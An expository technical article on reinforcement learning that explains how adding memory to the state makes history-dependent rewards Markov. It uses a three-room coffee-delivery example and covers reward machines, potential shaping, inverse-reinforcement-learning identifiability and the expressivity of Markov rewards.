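# State augmentation and reward equivalence: how the choice of state decides what behaviour can reveal about an objective

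## Rewards, histories and what behaviour reveals about a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and tries to work out which reward it was pursuing. The observer can rarely identify the reward completely, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, and a good deal of theory describes which ones do. That theory assumes a particular set of states, where a state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. Some objectives depend on things that this description leaves out, such as what happened earlier, and then the choice of states affects what the observer can conclude.

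### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) writes it as (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ). S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. The transition rule τ gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and μ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching s′. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

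When the agent runs, it produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted return of the trajectory is

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as about 0.66 if it comes four steps later. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The value function is the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows the policy, and the Q-function is the same thing for an agent that first takes a particular action:

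V(s) = E[G | s₀ = s],  Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here E is the average over everything random. An optimal policy has the highest expected return and takes only actions with the highest optimal Q in each state it reaches.

People are seldom that consistent, so much work on inferring rewards assumes an agent that favours better actions but gives every action some probability. The soft-optimal policy (in the machine learning literature, usually the maximum causal entropy policy) gets this from a bonus for entropy. Entropy, H(π(s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices in state s. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing there. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of R + (1/β)H, where β is a positive number that sets how little the bonus matters, and the solution is

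π(a | s) = exp(βQᵦ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQᵦ(s, a′))

Qᵦ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + (γ/β) log Σₐ′ exp(βQᵦ(s′, a′))]

The second line is the ordinary recursion for Q with a smoothed maximum in place of the maximum over next actions. The first line means that the relative probabilities of actions in a state depend only on differences in Qᵦ. With β = 5, for example, an action whose Qᵦ is 1 higher than another's is about 148 times as likely to be chosen. As β grows the agent approaches ordinary optimality, and as β goes to zero it picks at random.

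Economists reached the same formula but explain the randomness differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent always takes the best action, but its reward includes a random shock for each action that the agent sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the agent's actions appear to the observer with exactly the soft-optimal probabilities. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models produce the same distribution of states, actions and next states, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. The apparent randomness may therefore come from a part of the state that the observer never recorded.

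### Three things that can depend on the past

In a decision process, the dynamics, the reward and the policy can each be Markov or not, independently of the others. The dynamics are Markov if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The policy is Markov if it chooses actions based only on the current state. Non-Markov dynamics, rewards and policies depend on the history, which is the full sequence of states and actions so far.

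If the dynamics and the reward are both Markov, the agent loses nothing by using a Markov policy, since the best action maximises the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), which does not depend on anything before s. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied the case where only the reward is not Markov. They thought this was the common case, because it is usually not hard to describe a robot so that its movements are Markov, but the behaviour we want from it often extends over time. For example, a robot might earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. The value of an action can then depend on the history, so they let a policy map whole histories to actions.

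The dynamics can also depend on the past. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, distinguish two families of models. In a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads events, keeps a memory state and outputs rewards, only the reward depends on history, while in a regular decision process the dynamics do. They give the example of a freight planner with a history-dependent policy, who avoids a shipping lane for one period after each late delivery on it. If lateness on the lane carries over into the next period, the dynamics are history-dependent too, but the planner can never tell from their own records whether it does, because they never ship on the lane right after a delay.

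### The coffee errand

A small example shows what a history-dependent reward does. An agent moves between three rooms in a row: kitchen, hall and office. It can stay in either end room or move to the hall, but from the hall it must move to one of the end rooms. It picks up coffee whenever it is in the kitchen. When it reaches the office with coffee, it receives a reward of 1 and hands the coffee over. All other rewards are zero.

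The errand is a simplified version of a standard test problem. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte et al., 2020) uses an office laid out as a grid, where the agent has to deliver coffee without breaking the decorations. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) has a similar coffee task, with a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. In that task too, the agent's position on the grid does not determine the reward.

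The base state, before anyone adds memory to it, is the room the agent is in. The dynamics are Markov, since the room and the action determine the next room. The reward is not Markov, because a step from the hall to the office earns a reward of 1 or 0 depending on whether the agent has coffee. In the hall, the agent has coffee exactly when the last end room it visited was the kitchen.

The agent does best by repeating the loop kitchen, hall, office, hall, kitchen, which takes four steps and makes one delivery. An agent standing in the hall with coffee can therefore get a return of 1 + γ⁴ + γ⁸ + …, which is 1/(1 − γ⁴), or about 2.91 when γ = 0.9. If it turns back to the kitchen first, it is in the hall with coffee again two steps later, so its return is multiplied by γ². The same counting gives the values without coffee, where going to the office first delays the first delivery until the fifth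 step.

| In the hall | Value of going to the office | Value of going to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| with coffee | 2.91 | 2.36 |
| without coffee | 1.91 | 2.36 |

So the agent should move from the hall to the office in one case and to the kitchen in the other, although it is in the same room both times. The problem does not arise in the end rooms, because the agent always has coffee in the kitchen and never keeps it in the office.

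### What an observer can infer

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it for learning skills from experts and for finding out what natural systems optimise. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters.

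A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour, unless the observer also assumes that the agent would sometimes take each of the optimal actions. Even with that assumption, many rewards remain possible. Skalse and colleagues describe this ambiguity for any kind of data. Let f be the function that turns a reward into data, such as the soft-optimal policy for that reward or a ranking of trajectories. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for this data source if f(R₁) = f(R₂). This divides all rewards into reward equivalence classes, and they call the division the invariance partition of f. With unlimited data, the observer can identify the right class, but the data give no reason to prefer one reward in that class to another.

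The equivalence classes depend on the data source. If the observer could see the exact return of every part of a trajectory, including single steps, they would know the reward for every possible step, leaving almost no ambiguity. A policy reveals less about the reward. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Someone who only needs an optimal policy in the same environment can use any reward in the class, as long as all of them have the same optimal policies.

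The rewards that f sorts into groups are functions of a state, an action and a next state, so someone has to choose the states before f can sort the rewards.

### Potential shaping

The best-known way to change a reward without changing behaviour comes from attempts to speed up training. Designers often add small rewards for progress, and these can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts how a simulated bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius because its trainers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back earn a net reward of 1, so without discounting the bicycle can accumulate unlimited reward by repeating them.

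The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Potential shaping does this with a potential, a function Φ that gives one number to each state, and replaces R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this does to a return, add up the extra terms along a trajectory, each with its discount:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second against the third, and so on down the line. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Because γ is below 1 and Φ takes finitely many values, the first of these terms goes to zero as n grows, and so

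G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

Shaping changes every return from a given start by the same amount, whatever the agent does afterwards. It therefore preserves the order of the policies and which ones are optimal. The soft-optimal policy also stays the same, because the entropy bonus depends on the policy and shaping does not change it.

In the three-room example, let Φ be 0 in the kitchen, 1 in the hall and 2 in the office, with γ = 0.9. Moving from the hall to the office then adds 0.8 to the reward and moving back subtracts 1.1, so the round trip changes the discounted total by 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19. Moving from the hall to the kitchen subtracts 1 and moving back adds 0.9, so that round trip changes the total by the same amount, −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19.

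Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for optimal policies. They also proved a partial converse, that any other added term can change which policy is optimal in some environment. Jenner and colleagues, in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), proved the converse using far fewer environments. Porteus had a similar result in 1975, as Mahajan notes in *Reward Shaping* (2023). For the inverse problem, this invariance means that an observer who sees only a policy can never learn Φ, which is one unknown number per state.

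### A reward on the rooms alone

Suppose an observer watches the coffee errand, writes down only the rooms, and looks for a Markov reward on those three rooms that would explain it. Let x be the discounted reward, under some candidate, for going from the hall to the kitchen and straight back. Let y be the same for the office. The errand, starting in the hall without coffee, alternates between the two trips, and each trip takes two steps. Compare it with an agent that only ever shuttles between the hall and one of the end rooms:

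- Errand: (x + γ²y) / (1 − γ⁴)
- Kitchen every time: (x + γ²x) / (1 − γ⁴)
- Office every time: (y + γ²y) / (1 − γ⁴)

The kitchen shuttle beats the errand if x is larger than y, and the office shuttle beats it if y is larger. If x and y are equal, all three tie. So no reward on the three rooms makes the errand uniquely optimal, and any reward that makes it optimal also makes it optimal to walk in and out of the kitchen forever without delivering a cup. Potential shaping on the rooms cannot change this, because it shifts x and y by the same amount.

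Assuming that the agent is soft-optimal does not solve the observer's problem either. A soft-optimal policy defined only on the rooms gives the same probability of turning towards the office whether or not the agent has coffee. In the observer's log, the agent leaves the hall for the office half the time and for the kitchen the other half, which looks like indifference. Rawat and Rust make the general point that a deterministic choice looks random to anyone who sees only part of the state it depends on.

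This difficulty disappears if the observer also records whether the agent has coffee, because the errand's reward is Markov on that larger set of states. But the larger set also allows more candidate rewards, and a potential function on it has more free values. One way to try to compare objectives is by what the agent does after each history. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) does this by treating two reward machines as equivalent when their optimal policies give the same actions on histories. Those histories are still sequences of states that somebody chose to record, so a claim that two rewards are equivalent is incomplete unless it specifies which states it is relative to.

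## Adding memory to the state

The errand's reward depends on the past only because the base state leaves out the coffee. Designers can handle many history-dependent rewards, including this one, by adding a summary of the history to the base state and letting the reward depend on both. They first did this by hand, but Bacchus and colleagues wanted to automate it because finding a suitable summary can take a lot of ingenuity, especially if the enlarged problem must stay small enough to solve.

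### Building the augmented process

The construction begins with a set of memory states m and a choice of which one the agent starts in. In the errand, m is 1 if the agent has coffee and 0 otherwise. Its initial value is 1 if the agent starts in the kitchen and 0 if it starts in the hall or the office.

An update rule, m′ = δ(m, s, a, s′), gives the new memory state after each step. In the errand, the new memory state depends only on the old one and the room the agent enters. Entering the kitchen sets m to 1, entering the office sets it to 0, and entering the hall leaves it unchanged.

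The designer then forms the product of the base process and the memory. Its states are the pairs (s, m), its actions are the same as before, and its transition probabilities are

τ⁺((s′, m′) | (s, m), a) = τ(s′ | s, a) if m′ = δ(m, s, a, s′), and 0 otherwise

The base state therefore moves exactly as before, and the memory updates without affecting it. The last step is to define the reward on the pairs. In the errand, R⁺((s, m), a, (s′, m′)) is 1 if m = 1 and s′ is the office, and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov on the augmented states.

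Three rooms and two memory states make six pairs, but the agent can reach only four of them, since it always has coffee in the kitchen and never has any left in the office. The two hall states keep the values worked out earlier for the errand. From either end room the best move is to the hall, which takes one step and earns nothing, so V(kitchen) = γV(hall with coffee) and V(office) = γV(hall without coffee). With γ = 0.9, the values are:

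| Augmented state | Best move | Value |
|---|---|---|
| hall with coffee | to the office | 2.908 |
| kitchen | to the hall | 2.617 |
| hall without coffee | to the kitchen | 2.355 |
| office | to the hall | 2.120 |

To see how much the extra bit is worth, suppose that the agent has no memory and goes from the hall to the office with a fixed probability p, whether or not it has coffee. Let W₁ be its value in the hall with coffee and W₀ its value there without. A trip to an end room and back takes two steps, so

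W₁ = p(1 + γ²W₀) + (1 − p)γ²W₁

W₀ = pγ²W₀ + (1 − p)γ²W₁

For γ = 0.9 the solution is W₁ = p(1 − 0.81p)/0.19 and W₀ = 0.81p(1 − p)/0.19. Tossing a fair coin in the hall gives W₁ ≈ 1.57, a little over half of what the agent gets with memory. Always going to the office gives only W₁ = 1, because the agent delivers one cup and never fetches another. An agent that starts in the hall with coffee does best with p ≈ 0.62, which gives W₁ ≈ 1.62. One that starts there without coffee does best with p = ½, which gives W₀ ≈ 1.07. So the best memoryless rule is random, and it depends on the starting state. Neither happens if the dynamics and the reward are Markov, because then a single deterministic policy is best from every state.

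### Why an optimal policy carries back

Solving the augmented problem is useful only if the solution also solves the original one. Bacchus and colleagues call a Markov decision process an expansion of the original process if it meets three conditions. The conditions use the functions base(x), which removes the memory from an augmented state x, and start(s), which gives the augmented state for an agent that begins in s with no history.

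1. For every base state s, base(start(s)) = s.
2. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability p > 0, and x is any augmented state with base(x) = s, then there is exactly one x′ with base(x′) = s′ that a reaches from x with probability p.
3. Let s₀, …, sₙ be a possible trajectory and x₀, …, xₙ a possible augmented trajectory with the same base states and with x₀ = start(s₀). Then the history-dependent reward for s₀, …, sₙ equals the Markov reward at xₙ.

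The earlier definition attached rewards to states. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) restated it for rewards that also depend on actions in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*.

Under the first two conditions, every possible base trajectory corresponds to exactly one augmented trajectory from the right starting point, and the two are equally probable if the agent takes the same actions. By the third condition, they also have the same rewards. An agent can therefore use a policy for the augmented process in the base process. After each history, it works out which augmented state the history leads to and takes the policy's action for that state. Its expected return is the same in both processes.

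Conversely, an agent can run any history-dependent policy on the augmented process and get the same return as in the original. Because the augmented process has Markov dynamics and a Markov reward, some policy that depends only on the current augmented state does at least as well. An optimal policy of this kind is therefore also optimal for the original problem, even among policies that use the whole history. To follow it, the agent only needs to observe base states and actions, since it can compute the memory state from them.

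The product construction always meets the first two conditions, because δ gives exactly one new memory state for each step. Whether it meets the third depends on the memory. Suppose the bit recorded whether the agent had ever been in the kitchen. In the hall, an agent that has just fetched its first cup would then be in the same augmented state as one that has just delivered it, although only the first would earn a reward by going to the office.

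### Deriving the memory from a formula

A designer who can describe the rewarded histories in a formal language can leave the choice of memory to an algorithm. Bacchus and colleagues used a temporal logic of the past, whose formulas are true or false of a finite history. Apart from "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as "previously f", which means that f was true one step ago, and "f since g", which means that g was true at some point and f has been true ever since. The errand pays a reward of 1 whenever this formula is true:

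office and previously (not office since kitchen)

The part in brackets, c for short, is true exactly when the agent has coffee. To find out how to keep track of it, the algorithm uses regression, which works out what must have been true one step earlier for a formula to be true now. For c, this depends on the room the agent has just entered:

- In the kitchen, c is true whatever happened before.
- In the office, c is false whatever happened before.
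- In the hall, c is true if it was true one step earlier.

This is the update rule for the coffee bit. Regressing the whole formula through the office gives c, so the old value of the bit determines whether the agent gets a reward for entering the office.

In its simplest version, the algorithm labels each base state with the subformulas that are true of the history so far. It starts with histories of a single state and adds labelled states as it finds them to be reachable. If the reward formulas have a total length of L, each base state gets at most 2ᴸ labels. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward for Q being true now if P was true two steps ago. If P and Q are the only facts, there are four base states, and the expansion needs twelve states. Every label has to record whether P was true one step ago, and where Q is true, the label also has to record whether P was true two steps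 ago, because the current reward depends on it.

Brafman and colleagues use a logic that includes regular expressions, and they translate each reward formula into a finite automaton that reads the history step by step and accepts whenever the formula is true. The memory consists of the current states of all the automata, and the agent earns the reward for a formula whenever its automaton accepts. A designer can add a formula by adding an automaton, without changing the rest. This logic is also more expressive than the logic of 1996, which cannot describe a reward for every second delivery because it cannot distinguish even numbers from odd ones. In the worst case an automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of its formula, although Brafman and colleagues say that automata are usually quite small in practice.

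### Reward machines

A designer can also write down the automaton directly. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, define a reward machine as a tuple (U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ). U is a finite set of memory states, u₀ is the initial one, δᵤ gives the next memory state and δᵣ gives the reward. Both functions take the current memory state and the events of the latest step as input. A separate labelling function determines which events occurred, given what the agent observed before and after its action. For the errand, the events are entering the kitchen and entering the office:

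| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | enters kitchen | coffee | 0 |
| no coffee | enters office | no coffee | 0 |
| coffee | enters kitchen | coffee | 0 |
| coffee | enters office | no coffee | 1 |

Any other step leaves the memory unchanged and earns nothing.

An agent that knows the machine can learn faster. If it walks from the hall to the office without coffee, it can look up what the same step would have earned with coffee, and update its estimates for both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a learning method that does this, with a separate Q-function for each memory state. If the Q-values are stored in tables and the agent can fully observe the base state, the method converges to an optimal policy.

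### Pending actions, clocks and whole histories

Memory can come from a formula or a finite automaton, but it can also be a running total, such as the reward collected so far, or a probability distribution over facts that the agent cannot observe. If actions take effect late, it can be a list of the actions chosen but not yet carried out. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, study an agent whose actions take effect d steps after it chooses them, as can happen with robots or in financial trading. What happens next then depends on an action chosen d steps ago. The process becomes Markov again if the state includes the queue of pending actions. At each step the oldest action leaves the queue and the newest joins it.

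This memory is simple, but with |S| base states, |A| actions and a delay of d steps, it produces |S||A|ᵈ augmented states. The errand has three rooms and two actions in each, so a delay of ten steps would give 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 combinations of room and queue, without counting the coffee. Derman and colleagues proved that policy iteration, a standard way of computing optimal policies, can need a number of rounds proportional to |S||A|ᵈ.

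Derman and colleagues also looked for a way to replace the queue of pending actions with a clock. They proved that for any history-dependent policy and any starting state, there is a policy that depends only on the base state and the time step and yields the same joint probabilities for each action and the state in which the agent chose it. They concluded that such policies are enough to earn the maximal reward. But the reward depends on the state in which the action takes effect, and the theorem does not match actions with those states. If transitions are random, the queue can therefore still contain useful information. The algorithm they tested uses the queue by running the pending actions through an approximate model of the dynamics. This predicts the state in which a new action will take effect, and the algorithm chooses an action for that state. With delays of up to 25 steps, it did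 better than its rivals in 39 of 42 experiments.

For the errand, a clock would be enough memory for choosing actions. An agent that starts in the hall with coffee can go to the office at steps 0, 4, 8 and so on, and to the kitchen at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on, and earn the full 2.908 without keeping track of the coffee. But the reward is still not Markov on the room and the clock. At step 4, an agent in the hall has coffee if it went to the kitchen at step 2 and none if it went to the office, so the same move at the same time can earn 1 or 0. A clock is the right memory for some rewards, such as a reward for the nth state of a trajectory, whatever that state is.

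The most general memory is the whole history, which makes every history-dependent reward Markov. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the errand, the agent has two choices at every step, so after 20 steps there are 2²⁰ possible histories, more than a million, compared with four augmented states. Bacchus and colleagues point out that rewarding every state after a goal is first achieved requires only one bit of memory, but no fixed number of recent states is enough to determine that reward.

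Recording the last few states is simpler and sometimes works. In the errand, recording the previous room is enough because the agent cannot stay in the hall. If it could wait there, a record of any fixed length could fail, because the agent might wait longer than the record covers. The coffee bit would still work in that case.

### The smallest memory for a known reward

Two histories that end in the same base state need different memory states only if some continuation would earn different rewards after one than after the other. Otherwise, the designer can merge them. They can stay merged after the same further step, because every continuation from there will also earn the same rewards in both cases. The current group of merged histories and the next step therefore determine the next group, so these groups can serve as memory states.

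Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, proved that this merging gives the smallest expansion. An expansion is minimal exactly when the agent can reach every augmented state and no two augmented states with the same base state give the same rewards for every feasible continuation. In the errand, all histories that end in the kitchen form one group, and all those that end in the office form another. Histories that end in the hall form two groups, with and without coffee, so the minimum is four augmented states.

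The minimum number of states depends on whether the reward belongs to steps or to states. Thiébaux and colleagues attach it to states. The errand would then need five states, because the office would need two versions, one where the agent has just delivered a cup and one where it has not. They found the same effect when planning an elevator's route. Translations based on past-tense logic had separate states for the same set of delivered passengers, depending on who had just got out. Their own method worked out rewards one step ahead and did not need the extra states.

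How much larger the smallest expansion is than the original depends heavily on the reward. Thiébaux and colleagues compared several rewards involving n facts, in environments where any state can follow any other:

- For the first time that all n facts are true together, the number of states grows by a constant factor.
- For the n facts coming true in sequence from the start, it grows in proportion to n.
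- For all n facts having been true together n steps ago, it grows by a factor of about 2ⁿ.

The last of these needs so much memory because the agent has to keep a separate record for each of the last n steps.

The second version of Bacchus and colleagues' algorithm was supposed to produce the smallest expansion directly, but Thiébaux and colleagues found that it can fail if several formulas carry the same reward. If f₁ and f₂ are each worth r, the algorithm separates histories where only f₁ is true from histories where only f₂ is true, even if both have the same future. In one test, each of n facts earned the same reward if it had been true one step before. The 1996 algorithm produced an expansion that grew in proportion to n, while Thiébaux and colleagues' method produced one that was never more than three times the size of the original process.

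The same problem affects a theorem by Brafman and colleagues, which states that the augmented process is minimal if each automaton is minimal. Their proof treats the accepting states of different automata as distinct even when the rewards are equal, and it does not account for the limits the base process places on what can happen. For example, an accepting automaton for the errand has three states (no coffee, coffee and just delivered), so its full product with the three rooms has nine states, although five are enough.

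Finding the smallest expansion can take a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to know which continuations are feasible. Many planners build the state space while they search it and cannot look that far ahead. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, blind minimality, in which two histories share a memory state if every continuation earns the same reward after both, including continuations that the dynamics rule out. For example, suppose the agent earns a reward if q is true k steps after p. A blind-minimal expansion records p even if q can never be true at that point. In their experiments, working with the larger expansion was often faster than computing the smallest one.

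An agent can sometimes act well with less memory than it takes to compute the reward. If one reward is large enough, the agent may never pursue another whose condition takes memory to track. Thiébaux and colleagues saw the running time of some methods drop abruptly once the first reward was that large, because those methods could stop tracking the condition.

If the base state does not have Markov dynamics, the smallest memory that defines the reward can also be too little for choosing actions well. Toro Icarte and colleagues show this with a simulated agent that presses a button to make a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in. Defining the reward needs no memory, because eating the cookie always gives a reward of 1. But without memory, the agent cannot keep track of whether there is a cookie or which room it has already found empty. A reward machine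 with four states gives exactly the same rewards and records this information. Its states stand for no cookie, a cookie that could be in either room, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue room.

### Learning the memory

All of these constructions require knowing how the reward depends on the past or how the delay works. An agent that only receives the rewards has to find a suitable memory by trial and error. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, do this by applying the merging rule to experience. One of their methods keeps a list of histories, one for each memory state found so far, and a list of continuations to test them with. It treats two histories as equivalent until some continuation on the list earns a reward after only one of them. If the resulting automaton makes a wrong prediction, the method adds a history and a continuation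 that correct it. Meanwhile, the agent learns a policy on the product of the base state and the current automaton.

Gaon and Brafman proved that this method converges to an optimal policy if a finite automaton can recognise the rewarded histories and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. But to test a history, the agent has to make it happen, which can take very many attempts if the environment is random. Their implementation stops trying after a set number of attempts and records the history as unrewarded, a shortcut the proof does not cover.

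Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, train the memory and the policy together. One neural network takes the previous memory state, the last action and the new observation, and assigns a probability to each possible new memory state. A second network chooses an action from the memory state alone. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts both networks so that memory updates and actions that came before high rewards become more likely. They tested it on five tasks, including a maze in which 11 locations produce only 7 different observations, and a machine with hidden wear that the agent must decide when to repair. Over ten runs of a million steps per task, it outperformed two methods that train the memory to predict future observations. All three methods used the same memory size, but the other two ran with their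 developers' published settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The convergence theorem guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best policy.

Kar and colleagues also give a condition under which some policy based on the memory state does as well as any policy based on the full history. The condition is that the memory state and the current action determine both the reward and the probabilities of the next observation. In the errand, a memory state that records the room and the coffee meets this condition. Training does not directly optimize for the condition, though, because it only rewards a higher return. If every episode of the errand began in the hall with coffee, a network that counted steps would get the same return as one that kept track of the coffee, although the reward is Markov only with respect to the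 second network's memory.

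## Which objectives memory can make Markov and which it cannot

So far the designer has started from a reward, even if that reward depended on the past. People often describe what they want in other ways, such as listing the behaviours they would accept or choosing between risky plans. Some of these descriptions match no reward on the given states, and memory helps in only some of those cases.

### A task that fits no reward

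Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, where a policy picks one action for each state. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal from the start state and every other policy is worse. They prove that for some tasks and environments, no Markov reward expresses the task.

Their counterexample has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The task is to use each action in exactly one state. Policy 12 takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and the other policies are named the same way. Only 12 and 21 are acceptable. If some reward makes both of them optimal, then both actions must be optimal in s₀, since 12 takes one and 21 takes the other, and the same holds in s₁. But any combination of optimal actions is an optimal policy, so 11 and 22 are optimal too.

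The same thing happens in a grid world if the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever that is. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks had no matching reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

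### Remembering the earlier action

Suppose that in the two-state example both actions take the agent to the other state, and let the memory state be the agent's last action. The designer can now give a reward of 1 whenever the agent changes its action. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in s₀ gets a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 from policies 12 and 21 and 0 from policies 11 and 22, so the task is now expressible. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) credits this kind of repair to *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), which resolved the counterexample with a simple procedure for constructing states.

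But the task was a set of policies on two states, and only four such policies exist. Once the state includes the last action, there are five augmented states, counting the start, and 2⁵ = 32 policies. Eight of them earn the full 9. They behave exactly like 12 or 21 and differ only in what they would do in augmented states they never reach. Other policies behave in ways that none of the original four could. One repeats a₁, a₁, a₂, a₂, so it uses both actions in both states. The original task does not classify this policy as acceptable or unacceptable, but the new reward gives it a return of about 4.26, between the returns of the acceptable and unacceptable policies. A designer who adds memory in this way therefore also ranks behaviour that the task did not cover.

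Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, which adding memory cannot fix. The only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in the action it chooses in a single state, which the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so any reward gives them the same return, no matter what memory is added to the state.

### Preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues avoid the dependence on a set of policies by starting from preferences over histories. They wanted to find out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds, which is the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. They consider lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. Their first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility:

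- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance p of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

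Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u that gives each history a number and ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A designer can turn such a utility into a reward by giving the agent u(history with the new step) − u(history so far) at each step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. So for any objective that satisfies the axioms, remembering the whole history is enough to make the reward Markov, and the remaining question is how much of the history the agent can forget.

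The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, describes when it needs no memory at all. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the lottery A with t added at the front. The axiom requires the gap in value between t·A and t·B to be γ(t) times the gap between A and B, where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that can depend on the step. In terms of preferences alone, the person must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

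- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise A

In the coffee errand, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent observes only which room it is in. Let t be the step from the kitchen to the hall, A the step from the hall to the office, and B the step from the hall to the kitchen. On their own, A and B are both worth 0, because an agent that starts in the hall has no coffee. After t, A is worth 0.9 and B is still worth 0. The probability 1/(1 + γ) is about 0.526, so the first lottery is worth 0.526 × 0.9 ≈ 0.474 and the second is worth 0. Changing γ(t) cannot help, because the gap between A and B is 0 on their own and 0.9 after t, and no multiple of 0 is 0.9.

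If the observations include the coffee, A becomes the step from the hall to the office with coffee, which is worth 1 even on its own. The second lottery is then worth 0.474 × 1, the same as the first.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for some Markov reward r. The two-state task fails the fifth axiom because the better action in s₁ depends on what the agent did in s₀. Under the formula, the discount γ(t) for the earlier step can shrink the difference in utility between the actions in s₁, but cannot reverse it.

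### When each step also needs a multiplier

It might seem enough to require that the agent can ignore the past when it compares possible futures. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call this condition memorylessness. They proved that, together with the first four axioms, it gives a utility of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

where m(t) is a positive multiplier that may be larger than 1. Three steps are then worth r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃. Suppose, for example, that some bonus step doubles everything the agent earns afterwards. The agent should make the same choices after the bonus as it would in the same state without it, so its policy needs no memory. An ordinary sum of rewards does need memory, since the same delivery is worth twice as much after the bonus. One number is enough: if the memory state M is the product of the multipliers so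 far, the designer can pay M × r(t).

For m(t) to be 1 everywhere, preferences must satisfy a stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. They warn that inverse reinforcement learning may describe an agent's preferences badly if they are not additive. Bowling and colleagues showed that memorylessness is equivalent to their own fifth axiom if γ(t) can exceed 1.

### Objectives with different discount rates

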